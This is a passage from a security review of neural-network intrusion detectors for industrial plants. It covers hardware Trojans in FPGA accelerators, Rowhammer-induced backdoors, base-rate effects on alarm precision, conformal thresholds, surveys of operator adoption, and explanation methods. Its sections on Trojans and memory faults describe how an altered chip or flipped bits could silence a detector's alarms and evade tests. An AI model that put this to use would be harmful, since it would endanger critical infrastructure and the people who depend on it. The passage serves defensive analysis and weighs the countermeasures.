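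The altered designs used up to 6.71% more look-up tables than the clean design, and their speed stayed within 4% of it. In ten of the twelve, the reported power was slightly lower. But an ordinary test on the finished board would have exposed these Trojans, because they started to act at the fifth image. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the Trojan wait for many more images. Their experiment demonstrates a gap in FINN's own check, but it is weaker evidence that a careful customer would miss the Trojan.

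An attacker may not need to know the model in advance. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a Trojan in a commercial accelerator that stays inactive until the attacker programs it, after the customer has started using the chip. The Trojan then replaces a few of the model's parameters inside the accelerator. The researchers demonstrated it on a system that recognises traffic signs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it added only 0.24% to the circuit.

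### Memory faults, which need no altered chip

Attackers can also change a model's parameters in the memory of an ordinary computer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped which bits flip in three commercial memory modules, then arranged a model's parameters in memory so that the flipped bits created a backdoor.

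In tests of two networks on CIFAR-10, the trigger was a learned pattern in the corner of the image. About 90% of the images with the pattern received the attacker's label on all three modules. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 90% and 94% before the attack and at least 83% after it. On one of the networks, the pattern alone deceived the undamaged model in 49% or 62% of cases, depending on the number format, so the memory faults account for only part of the attack's success there.

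The attacker needs a copy of the model, time to map the memory, and the ability to run a program on the same machine, though without special privileges. An attacker could meet these conditions if the detector runs on a cloud server or on a plant server shared with other software. A sealed device that runs only the detector would be much harder to attack this way.

The damage disappears when the operator reloads the model from disk, so regular reloading limits how long it can last, but it also removes the evidence. Roy and colleagues propose keeping the model out of vulnerable parts of the memory. In their test this restored accuracy to 91% and left the attacker with only the effect of the pattern. Depending on the module, it meant avoiding between 7% and 61% of the memory. *HASHTAG* (2021) proposes to detect changed parameters while the model is running by comparing signatures calculated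 from them. This addresses memory faults, but it would not reveal a Trojan that changes only the output.

### From image classifiers to intrusion detectors

Researchers have already built intrusion detectors with the products that these Trojans target. Khandelwal and colleagues used FINN for their car detector, and so did *Exploring Highly Quantised Neural Networks for Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN* (2024). In *A Lightweight Multi-Attack CAN Intrusion Detection System on Hybrid FPGAs*, Khandelwal and Shreejith (2024) ran another detector on Xilinx's Deep Learning Processing Unit, the accelerator that Ahmed and colleagues say *Evil from Within* targeted. These studies didn't test for Trojans, but a Trojan that acts on a classifier's final scores should work much the same way whether the network classifies photographs or messages.

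A detector is in one respect an easier target than an image classifier. To change an image's label, the payload has to raise one score above all the others. An autoencoder detector compares a single error with a threshold, so the payload can suppress an alarm by changing that error or the one bit that holds the verdict. In the earlier example, dividing the error of 0.005 by ten would give 0.0005, half the threshold. Clements and Lao's distinction between causing any wrong answer and causing a specific one also disappears when there are only two verdicts, because the only wrong answer during an attack is "safe".

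Suppressing the alarm is harder if the chip returns only the reconstructed readings and a separate computer calculates the error, because the payload would then have to change many values. It could simply return the original readings, which gives an error of zero. But real sensors are noisy and the network is imperfect, so normal operation should almost never produce an error of exactly zero over many readings. An owner can set a lower limit on the error as well as an upper one and investigate anything outside them.

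Odetola and colleagues' payload replaces the input with a stored one. When the inputs are sensor readings, this corresponds to a full replay. An attacker on the network would need control of every reading to do this, but a Trojan inside the detector would already have it. The Trojan would have to keep replacing readings throughout the attack, because replacing one second's readings has little effect on a 60-second average.

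A silenced detector is also harder to notice than a broken image classifier. People see when a photograph of a cat has the wrong label, but a detector that always returns "safe" is right whenever nobody is attacking the plant. With the shares of attack moments given earlier, its accuracy on the test data would be 88% for SWaT and 94% for WADI, although its recall would be zero.

Other differences make the attack less likely. A silent detector does no damage by itself, so the attacker also needs a way into the plant, possibly years after the chip was made. A counter would have to run out after the owner's tests but before the attack on the plant. With an input trigger, the attacker would have to produce the right readings or packets at the right time. Anyone who can already change the detector's software doesn't need a Trojan. The effort suits a state with influence over a supplier and a long-term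 interest in a particular plant much better than an ordinary criminal group.

### Finding a Trojan, or making it harmless

The simplest precaution is to test the finished device with thousands of inputs and compare each output with that of the original model. This would have exposed every Trojan in Ahmed and colleagues' table, including those that barely changed the accuracy. It can't rule out a slower trigger, because at one verdict a second, a 25-bit counter can run for more than a year before it triggers the Trojan. Amgain and colleagues argue that testers are also very unlikely to find the rare internal state that activates a Trojan like theirs, since a network has too many possible states to try.

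Design verification avoids this problem by comparing the circuit's design with the model instead of waiting for a trigger. Amgain and colleagues call for design software that does this, and Ahmed and colleagues plan to evaluate such checkers, but neither study tested one. Verification would also need access to the design, which a plant owner who buys a finished product rarely has, and it would miss changes the foundry makes afterwards.

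Laboratories can look for such changes by removing a chip's layers one by one and photographing them under an electron microscope. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that high-quality images of one type of layer cost 16 times as much as images of the metal layers, and that the smallest Trojans are extremely difficult to find in large modern designs. The method destroys the chip, so the owner can check only a sample. A chip can also include a circuit that checks for Trojans, but whoever alters the chip can alter that circuit too.

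Side-channel measurement leaves the chip intact. Engineers measure its power use or timing and compare the results with those of a chip known to be clean, called a golden circuit. The difference has to stand out from the normal variation between chips, and an owner may have no golden circuit. Amgain and colleagues call their Trojan undetectable because it is small, but they did not try any hardware detection method. The claim is plausible for an increase of 0.01% and less plausible for the 3.39% increase on their compact accelerator. Many intrusion detectors are small networks, so a Trojan in a chip made only for intrusion detection could be easier to measure than one in a large image processor.

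Designers can also try to force attackers to use a larger Trojan. In one of Clements and Lao's tests, using a function that limits each neuron's output raised the share of neurons an attacker had to alter from 0.09% to 1.51%. They suggest combining side-channel measurement with adversarial training for the same purpose, though adversarial training cannot repair an altered circuit. Neither measure helps much if the Trojan changes the final verdict instead of the neurons.

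Odetola and colleagues propose withholding information from the chip designer, either by supplying distorted test images or by giving different layers to unrelated companies. This makes it harder to choose a trigger that depends on typical values inside the network, but it offers little protection against Ahmed and colleagues' Trojan, which needs only a counter and the last layer.

For a process-based detector, the best option is probably to repeat the calculation on a trusted computer. The plant stores the detector's input readings and the errors it returned, and an ordinary computer runs the same model on the same readings. Any difference beyond rounding points to a fault in the chip, whatever the trigger was. This works against Amgain and colleagues' Trojan because the model gives the right answer on clean hardware, which is also why software defences fail. At 5 milliseconds per set of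 readings, a laptop could check a day of one-second data in about seven minutes. The comparison has to use records that bypass the suspect chip, and a nightly check may come too late to prevent damage. An owner who can run the check continuously may not need the dedicated chip.

The trusted computer may be too slow to check every verdict when network traffic is fast, but it could check a random sample. Suppose a Trojan suppresses 60 verdicts. If the computer checks 1% of all verdicts, it has a 55% chance of missing all 60. If it checks 10%, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Operators can also feed a recorded attack into the detector from time to time to see whether it raises an alarm. This would reveal a detector that has permanently stopped raising alarms, but not a Trojan that activates only on a specific input.

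If every verdict matters and arrives within milliseconds, the owner can run the model on a second chip from a different supplier. A Trojan in one chip then shows up as a disagreement between the two, unless the attacker has compromised both. The supply chains must also be independent, because two suppliers may use the same foundry or circuit blocks, and two boards configured with the same altered copy of FINN would contain the same Trojan. The second chip adds cost, and if the two chips round numbers differently, they will sometimes disagree near the threshold even when neither has a Trojan. With only two chips, the operators can't tell which one is wrong, so they have to treat a lasting disagreement as a possible attack until they have checked both.

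## What does it mean that the verdict is probabilistic?

A detector can be wrong some of the time even if it runs on a reliable chip, learns from clean data and faces no deception. People often call its verdict probabilistic for this reason, but the word can mean four different things, not all of which should worry a plant owner.

Sometimes "probabilistic" means only that the verdict comes from comparing a learned score with a threshold. The autoencoder in the earlier example returns an error of 0.005, and the decision rule compares it with a threshold of 0.001. Neither number estimates the probability of an attack, so an error five times the threshold doesn't mean an attack is five times as likely.

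It can also mean that the detector is sometimes wrong. The WADI detector flagged 68% of attack moments and 1% of normal ones. These are averages over a test set, so an operator can't use them to tell whether the current alarm is a mistake. They also depend on whether researchers count moments or whole attacks. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested an autoencoder on SWaT that reached an F1 score of 0.72 but, by their count, detected only five of 41 attacks. One long attack made up over 40% of the attack data, so any detector that caught it scored well.

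Others mean a confidence score. A network traffic classifier may return "attack" with a score of 0.97, which looks like a probability. If the classifier is calibrated, about 97 out of 100 verdicts with that score will be correct, but training a network for accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration.

Finally, "probabilistic" can mean that the output is random. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into large language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. A trained detector normally has no random step, so it gives the same verdict on the same input. A reading of 0.90 may set off an alarm in the morning and not in the afternoon, but only because the other readings in the window have changed.

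Chance affects training, because a network usually starts from random parameters. Blakely trained each of his 11 detectors five times with different random seeds and measured the AUC, the probability that a disturbed moment scores higher than a normal one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). Six detectors had the same AUC every time, to four decimal places. On the real plant, the autoencoder's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.039 on average and 0.125 in the worst case. Although each trained network gives the same verdict on the same input, two networks with the same design and training data can differ noticeably in quality, so an owner should test the one that will run in the plant.

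### What a written rule offers

A rule checker also gives the same verdict whenever the readings are the same. One SWaT rule on Jia and colleagues' list requires both outlet pumps to be off two seconds after the first tank's level is at or below 250 mm. An engineer can explain this rule, because running on an empty tank may damage a pump. They can also test it by draining the tank, and predict that a faulty level sensor will cause a false alarm.

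Rules also have errors and somewhat arbitrary numbers. Somebody chose the 12 seconds, and a worn valve that takes 13 will set off an alarm without any attack. The rule's main advantage is that an engineer can work out many of its errors before they occur, in this case by reading the rule and timing the valve. To find a neural detector's errors, the engineer has to test it on readings, and adversarial examples show that the result for one set of readings may not hold for a very similar set.

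### How many flagged seconds are real?

Precision, as noted earlier, depends on how common attacks are. People tend to leave this out when they estimate probabilities, which is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences with Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm,

P(I|A) = P(I) · P(A|I) / [P(I) · P(A|I) + P(¬I) · P(A|¬I)]

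P(I) is the share of moments that belong to an attack, P(A|I) is the recall, and P(A|¬I) is the false-positive rate. The result, P(I|A), is the precision an owner can expect.

If one second in 10,000 belongs to an attack, a plant is under attack for 53 minutes a year, probably far more than most plants experience. A detector with the WADI scores that classifies every second would flag six of the roughly nine attack seconds in a day. It would also flag 1% of the normal seconds, or 864. Only about 0.7% of the flagged seconds would belong to an attack, compared with 77% on the WADI test data, where attacks make up about 6% of the moments.

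| Recall | False-positive rate | Normal seconds flagged per day | Share of flagged seconds that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.01 | 864 | 0.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 864 | 1.0% |
| 0.68 | 0.001 | 86 | 6% |
| 0.68 | 0.0001 | 9 | 40% |

Lowering the false-positive rate improves the result a great deal, while perfect recall would barely improve it. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of one in 1,000. CISA advises owners to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

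The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems. In the first row of the table, a verdict of "safe" is correct 99.997% of the time, but somebody who always answered "safe" without looking at the plant would be correct 99.99% of the time.

Adjacent flagged seconds merge into one alarm, so operators would receive fewer than 864 alarms a day. The two false alarms in the live test at WADI lasted ten minutes each. If the 864 daily seconds came in stretches of that length, operators would get about ten false alarms a week, which they could probably investigate. But the seconds of a real attack merge as well. If the year's 53 minutes of attack were a single event, operators would see one real alarm among more than 500 false ones.

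The number of alarms also depends on how often the detector produces a score. Blakely's LSTM produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scored each sample, so at the same false-positive rate it would interrupt operators less often. An owner comparing two products therefore needs to know the expected number of alarms per week as well as the false-positive rate.

### Is probability itself the obstacle?

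Engineers already accept that safety equipment can fail. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range for the acceptable probability of a dangerous failure. Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the probability that the valve is faulty at a random moment is about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. An engineer can support this estimate with failure records from similar valves, and can halve the probability by testing twice as often.

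A detector with a well-supported error rate would therefore be nothing new in a plant. The difficulty is that a valve fails when a part wears out or breaks, whereas a detector misjudges certain readings every time they occur, although nothing in it is broken. Its error rate depends on how common they are, so the rate can change when the plant changes or an attacker deliberately produces those readings. IEC 61508 makes a related distinction by setting numerical targets for random hardware failures but dealing with design and software faults mainly by prescribing how engineers must develop and check the system.

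The available data can't show that the error rate is low either. If a detector caught all 36 attacks in the SWaT recordings, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this limit assumes that future attacks will resemble the researchers' attacks. False-positive rates are easier to measure because normal data are plentiful, but researchers don't always measure them on new data. Blakely set his thresholds on data the detectors had trained on, and he acknowledges that he did not measure the resulting bias. In the live test at WADI, the detector flagged nearly 5% of normal seconds, compared with 1% on the recorded data. The live figure comes from two alarms, which are too few to establish a rate, but an owner still has little reason to rely on the 1% figure.

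An average error rate also doesn't apply to an attacker who looks for readings that the detector misses. Attackers who find such readings can reuse them until the detector changes. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, falsifying four sensors was enough to cut the WADI detector's recall to 0.12.

CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that current international standards for AI mostly suit IT. So an owner who wants to treat a detector like a certified safety device has few established procedures to follow.

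### When a confidence figure means what it seems to mean

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For every stated value q,

P(attack | stated probability = q) = q

If a detector assigns a 0.90 probability of attack to 1,000 moments, about 900 of them should fall within attacks. Engineers can check this on labelled data that they kept out of training. If only 600 of the 1,000 were attacks, they can add a correction that turns 0.90 into 0.60. They can convert an autoencoder's error into a probability in the same way, provided they have labelled attacks. The correction makes the probabilities more accurate, but it normally keeps the scores in the same order, so the detector gets no better at separating attacks from normal operation.

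Calibrated probabilities are reliable only if future data resemble the labelled data, including in the proportion of attacks, which is almost certain to be different in a working plant. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on data in which 12% of the moments belong to attacks, as in the SWaT test data. The odds of an attack before seeing the readings are 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.136. A stated probability of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the readings have raised the odds by a factor of 66. In a plant where one second in 10,000 belongs to an attack, the same readings raise the odds from 0.0001 to 0.0066. The detector still shows 90%, but the correct probability is about 0.7%.

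An owner who knew the true base rate could correct for this, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often an individual plant is attacked. Drift causes a further error, because normal readings begin to receive scores that used to indicate an attack. An attacker can cause the opposite error by using false readings to lower an attack's score. The detector then reports a low probability of attack, because nearly all moments with that score in the calibration data were normal.

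### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the need to estimate how likely an attack is, and instead limits the rate of false alarms. The owner chooses a tolerable false-positive rate α and sets aside n normal moments that the detector did not learn from. The detector calculates their scores, s_1 to s_n. For a new moment with score s, it then computes

p = (1 + number of s_i ≥ s) / (n + 1)

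and raises an alarm if p is at most α. Suppose n is 999 and α is 0.01. If four of the earlier scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.005 and the alarm sounds. If 30 are, p is 0.031 and it does not.

The guarantee follows from ranking. If the new moment is normal and comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. It therefore ranks among the ten highest no more than 1% of the time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the guarantee is largely independent of the model that produces the scores, so the owner doesn't need to understand the network.

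The necessary assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the normal moments would have been equally probable. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as a formal version of a stable process under control. Sensor readings fit this assumption poorly even in a stable plant, because each second's readings resemble those from the second before. For example, 999 consecutive seconds cover less than 17 minutes, and a tank may have been filling that whole time.

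The guarantee also covers only normal moments, so a program that ignored the readings and flagged 1% of all seconds at random would satisfy it. With α at 0.01 and a recall of 0.68, only 0.7% of the flagged seconds in the earlier example would still be part of a real attack.

Small details in the decision rule can remove the guarantee. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for a machine's current state, and claims to limit the false-alarm rate to α. But its rule reports a fault whenever the list contains a fault label, even if the list also contains "normal". A healthy machine can have both labels on its list, so the paper's proof doesn't support the claimed limit. The limit would hold if the rule reported a fault only when "normal" was missing from the list.

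### A test on the water treatment plant

Koistinen and colleagues applied a conformal threshold to SWaT. Their detector is a neural network that learns which sensors and actuators are related and uses these relations to reconstruct the readings. They set the threshold on the increase in the score from one moment to the next:

c_t = max(0, s_t − s_{t−1})

A sudden jump raises an alarm, but a slow rise may not, so a patient attacker could avoid detection. The detector makes a decision every ten seconds, so its α of 0.001 allows about one false alarm every three hours.

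Compared with a threshold chosen to give the highest F1 score, this one lowered the false-positive rate from 0.004 to 0.001 and raised the number of attacks detected from 15 to 20 out of 41. The F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.03 because the alarm sounds when the detector's score jumps and is then silent for most of the attack. An operator might well prefer this threshold despite its lower F1 score. However, the detector identified the source of the attack or a directly affected component in only 15 of the 20 cases, so some of the other five detections may have been luck.

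The researchers couldn't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 0.001 with about a week of normal data. They cite an earlier claim that even one false alarm every six months can be too many in industry, which would require a rate below one in a million. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of normal moments set aside for calibration, so a threshold of one in a million needs at least 999,999 of them. Collecting one every ten seconds takes 116 days, during which the plant must remain stable and free of attacks.

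SWaT did not remain stable. When the researchers ran the 2015 detector on normal data from 2017, the false-positive rate rose to about 0.01, ten times the intended limit. Recalculating the threshold from the 2017 data, without changing the network, restored the false-positive rate on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer detected attacks well. Retraining the network on the 2017 data had the same result. The 2019 recordings contain too few attacks to measure the loss precisely, but they show that an owner who monitors only the number of false alarms could believe that a nearly useless detector is working.

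A rising number of alarms has some value as a warning. If far more than one normal moment in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the plant no longer behaves as it did during calibration. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts to such changes without retraining the underlying model. This could reduce false alarms caused by drift, but any threshold that follows recent data may also follow readings that an attacker has falsified, as in the earlier poisoning example.

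### What the guarantee covers during an attack

The conformal guarantee only limits alarms during normal operation, so an attacker can hide an attack without breaking it. The attacker can lower recall to zero while the false-positive rate stays exactly at α. An attacker can break the guarantee by altering normal readings so that they set off alarms, or by poisoning the data the owner uses to calculate the threshold.

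Conformal methods can limit missed detections instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for an alarm that detects fire in camera images. The method needs examples of fires that are exchangeable with later ones. An intrusion detector would need recorded attacks that are exchangeable with future attacks. Few plants have any such recordings, and an attacker who knows which attacks the owner used for calibration has good reason to choose a different one.

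## Why do operators hesitate to adopt these detectors?

Even if an owner could reliably limit false alarms, operators would still have to work out what each alarm means. Researchers have proposed hundreds of industrial detectors, but AI-based ones are uncommon in practice. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) investigated why in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewing 18 practitioners who protect industrial plants. Their poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the interviewees.

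### What happens after an alarm

Fung and colleagues divide the work on alarms into three stages. Engineers first set up the detection system. During an incident, operators diagnose the alarm and coordinate a response. Afterwards, staff analyse the stored alarms and improve the rules that trigger them. Practitioners often struggle with the later tasks, such as diagnosis, but most research on neural detectors deals only with raising the alarm.

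An operator can't tell from the word "attack" on a screen what triggered the alert. If a detector flags an unusually low tank level, a valve may be leaking, the sensor may be failing, a colleague may have changed a setpoint, or an attacker may be draining the tank. A technician can repair the valve or the sensor, but an attack might justify stopping the plant.

Diagnosis is harder when no single person has all the necessary knowledge. In *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, Nunes, Kayan and colleagues (2024) consulted three experts from different ICS security companies. They said that most people in a plant can't interpret network data, and that safety engineers tend not to look at intrusion alerts. An IP address rarely helps them, because they need to know what the device controls. An alert usually goes from the operations team to specialised engineers,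 then to security analysts and eventually to the board, and each group has its own view of when to act. The experts said that decisions come very late and that the right response sometimes depends on luck.

They also wanted alerts to include the likely effect on safety and the likely cost. Stopping production to contain an attack may be expensive, and deliveries of raw material keep arriving while the plant is idle. Without an estimate of what the attack could cost, a manager can't compare it with the cost of stopping.

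These studies can identify obstacles but can't measure how common they are. Even if 18 interviewees were a random sample and nine of them named an obstacle, the true share among practitioners could be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. Nunes and colleagues' three experts were security specialists, so their account of what operators understand is partly second-hand. They advised the researchers to consult more people who routinely run a plant. The experts also approved of the proposed designs, but the researchers had based those designs on the experts' earlier answers.

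### Is the statistical verdict the problem?

The three experts did not object to uncertainty. They wanted each alert to come with a confidence rating and a log showing how the system had calculated the rating. They also accepted that cost estimates would never be exact, as long as the system showed how uncertain they were.

In the proposed design, however, the rating comes straight from the classifier. When attacks are rare, this rating can greatly overstate the probability of an attack. Operators who found that most of their "90%" alerts were false would soon ignore the rating.

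Fung and colleagues identified barriers including limited data collection and low trust in vendor technology. Their poster also lists technical capability and regulatory requirements. Of these barriers, only low trust in the technology could include an objection to statistics itself.

False alarms are a more concrete problem. In *Twenty Years and Counting*, a set of recommendations from Idaho National Laboratory (a US government research centre), Eggers and Anderson (2023) calculate that a detector that wrongly flags 2% of one-second readings would give staff 1,728 false alarms a day to evaluate. (They call this a "98% false positive rate", evidently meaning that the other 98% of readings raise no alarm.) They expect operators to stop using such a detector or become complacent.

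Many of these would merge into longer alarms, but people can stop responding to false alerts in much less extreme conditions. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study not specifically about security, describes three participants who received an email whenever software detected a possible anomaly and came to ignore the emails because of false alerts.

Statistical verdicts thus put operators off mainly because they lead to false alarms. Operators would probably respond the same way to a written rule that raised as many. None of these sources ranks the obstacles, but their evidence points much more strongly to false alarms and the effort of diagnosing them than to a dislike of probability.

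### Regulation, data and vendors

According to Eggers and Anderson, research on machine learning for intrusion detection in OT began in the early 2000s. Twenty years later, they found that the technology had achieved limited commercial success in OT and even less in the nuclear industry.

Eggers and Anderson illustrate the role of regulation with software that monitors instruments and identifies those that need calibration. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK has used such software with its regulator's approval since 2005. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the same method only in 2021, for deciding how often to check the calibration of pressure, level and flow transmitters. Regulators can therefore accept a judgement based on data, but it may take them many years. Eggers and Anderson think a plant is unlikely to install an AI-based intrusion detector on a safety-related control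 system.

Operators can get approval much more easily for a detector that sits on the business network and reads a copy of the historian's data, because corporate procedures apply instead of plant engineering procedures. But the data pass through more systems before reaching the detector, which gives an intruder more places to alter them. The copy may also have gaps, which complicate training and detection.

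The data are difficult to work with even when there is no intruder. Nuclear plants usually behave predictably, but their readings are noisy, and start-ups, shutdowns and planned power changes alter the normal pattern. A model trained on one system may not work on another system in the same plant, let alone in a different plant.

Survey respondents seem less worried about data. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Respondents said the biggest limits on using AI for defence were a lack of AI-specific skills or resources and doubts about whether they could trust the technology. Hardly anyone cited poor data quality. This doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, because a plant can have accurate data but store too little of it. Owners who haven't yet tried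 to train a detector may also not know what data they lack.

The lack of skills and the distrust of vendors probably reinforce each other. Most owners would have to buy a detector. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* reports that only two companies had developed their own AI-based methods, while four relied on commercial products. Yet 80% of the recent industry papers it identified described successful self-developed algorithms. An owner without AI specialists can't easily check a vendor's claims, and has good reason to doubt them because benchmark scores poorly predict performance in real plants.

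Researchers have contributed to the problem by studying subjects that few owners care about. Eggers and Anderson observe that the literature is full of complex, stealthy attacks, although detectors still have trouble with simple ones. They doubt that a sophisticated detector for a single component, such as a reactor's pressurizer, could be a viable product. They also warn that many nuclear facilities could not justify buying a high-performance computer to run one. But some of the neural detectors described earlier run easily on a laptop.

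### How many plants use AI for detection?

Recent surveys suggest that owners are interested but give very different figures for actual use. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) presents a survey by the research firm Takepoint, sponsored by Nozomi and another security vendor. Trend's *Honeywell* summarises a survey published by Honeywell, which also sells OT security products. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) describes a third survey, by the vendor Palo Alto Networks, of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders.

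| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | AI-enabled threat detection | 72% |
| Honeywell | Autonomous or agentic threat detection | 23% |
| Takepoint | AI for threat detection and alerting | 33.8% |
| Takepoint | AI for network monitoring and anomaly detection | 31.5% |
| Takepoint | AI deployed for several OT security functions | 7.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks | AI in four or more operational areas, including maintenance | 19% |

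Honeywell's figure for threat detection is more than twice Takepoint's. The surveys asked different people different questions, and respondents might call anything from a simple statistical baseline to a neural network "AI-enabled". All three sponsors sell security products and benefit if AI appears widespread or urgently needed. None of the figures measures how many plants use a deep-learning detector on sensor readings.

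Still, outright rejection seems rare. In the Takepoint survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, and 69.9% thought its benefits outweighed its risks. About half of those who saw a net benefit still saw material risks, including unreliable results and manipulation of the model. Just over a third of all respondents had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation or supply-chain compromise, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls, having tested them. Plants without that confidence have good reason to hesitate over deployment, given how easily some detectors can be deceived.

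Operators also have to divide their attention between a new detector and the security tools they already use. The organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey run an average of seven security tools, and 59% of respondents said the tools make operations more complicated. Just over half still sort alerts by a standard severity score or by hand.

### How to calculate a sensor's share in an alarm

Researchers often propose explanation as the remedy for mistrust. Most of their methods are attribution methods, which give each sensor or actuator a number for its contribution to the alarm. For a reconstruction-based detector, the simplest method is to divide up the error:

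share of sensor i = (x_i − x̂_i)² / Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

In the earlier three-sensor example, the third sensor, which read 0.90, accounts for 0.0144 of the total error of 0.0149, or 97%. The operator would know to check that sensor first.

A saliency map instead uses the gradient, which measures how much the detector's score would change if each reading changed slightly. Attackers use the same kind of gradient in FGSM. Integrated gradients average the gradient over many steps between a normal reference state and the actual readings, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

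Other methods need only the detector's inputs and outputs. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) varies the readings many times, records the detector's score each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, using that model's weights as the explanation.

Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Let v(S) be the detector's score when the readings in the set S have their actual values and all others have typical normal values. With N as the set of all n readings, the contribution of reading i is

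φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The method inserts the actual readings one at a time, notes how much each changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose a tank level is slightly unusual, a pump's status is normal by itself, and the two contradict each other. The score is 1 with only the actual level in place, 0 with only the actual pump status, and 5 with both. The level adds 1 if it goes first and 5 if it goes second, so it contributes 3 on average. The pump adds 0 if it goes first and 4 if it goes second, so it contributes 2.

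The two contributions add up to the full score, but they don't show which reading is false. The level may be wrong, or the pump may have stopped while its reported status stayed the same. An exact calculation also takes too long for a large plant. WADI's 82 sensors have about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations, so software has to estimate the result from a sample of them.

### When attribution names the right component

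In a 2024 security conference paper, Fung and colleagues tested eight attribution methods, including saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA, which is related to LIME. They modified a chemical plant simulator to generate more than 200 attacks, trained several kinds of neural detector, and checked whether each method identified the manipulated sensor or actuator. The methods performed well on some attacks, and a combination of methods did better than any single one.

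Attribution was less accurate early in an attack and when the attacker manipulated an actuator with only two states. Early attribution probably suffers because a small initial deviation hardly stands out from the ordinary errors of other sensors. Two-state actuators are probably difficult because a gradient describes the effect of a slight change, which is meaningless for a pump that is either on or off. Both weaknesses matter because operators can prevent the most damage early in an attack, and attackers often do harm by switching pumps and valves.

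In a test by Koistinen and colleagues on SWaT, a physical testbed, an operator who relied on their detector would have started looking in the wrong place for five of the 20 attacks it detected.

Kornkamon Mathuros, Sarad Venugopalan and Sridhar Adepu at the University of Bristol also worked with SWaT data, combining two detectors, according to *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* in Communications of the ACM. DeepSVDD is a neural network that learns to place normal readings close together and flags those that fall far away. ECOD is a statistical method that measures how extreme each reading is. Of the 41 attacks, 40 set off at least one detector. Whenever either raised an alarm, the researchers ran the explanation methods SHAP, LIME and accumulated local effects, plus integrated gradients for DeepSVDD.

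ECOD detected more attacks than DeepSVDD but raised more false alarms, while DeepSVDD found attacks that ECOD missed. The researchers recommend using both, which improves detection, but operators would receive at least as many false alarms as from the worse detector alone and would have to look at an explanation for each. The article doesn't report how often the explanations named the right component, so the detection results aren't evidence that the explanations work.

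Even when an attribution method correctly names a level sensor, operators may not know whether the sensor is failing or its reading was falsified, because both can produce identical values. Staff still have to compare the reading with a manual measurement, the maintenance log or the network records. Eggers and Anderson define explainability as the ability to determine why a system behaves as it does, for example because of a normal load change, worn equipment or a cyber incident. They suggest expanding detectors to identify and explain all anomalies, which would make them useful on the many days without an attack.

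### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An operator can feel more confident after reading an explanation and still make the wrong decision. A good test would therefore give operators real and false alarms, with and without explanations, and count their correct diagnoses. Neither Fung and colleagues' attribution study nor the Bristol work ran such a test. Nunes and colleagues asked experts for their opinion of a design rather than measuring what people do with it.

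Some evidence about the effect of explanations comes from security operations centres, where analysts handle alerts from ordinary computer networks. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (Skrodelis and Romanovs, 2026) reviews studies in which explanations increased analysts' confidence and helped them prioritise alerts. It calls the relationship between the quality of explanations and the accuracy of decisions "nuanced".

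In a study by Weerts and colleagues (2019), participants judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, sometimes with a SHAP explanation and sometimes without. The explanations influenced how people reasoned but made no significant difference to their performance. The participants were not plant operators, so the result may not carry over. A plant engineer who sees the name of a pump in an explanation can go and inspect it, and may benefit more than someone who only sees a list of data fields.

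Few industrial studies can settle the question. Skrodelis and Romanovs compared ten recent studies of ICS detectors, and only two of those studies used explanation methods.

### Can an attacker mislead the explanation?

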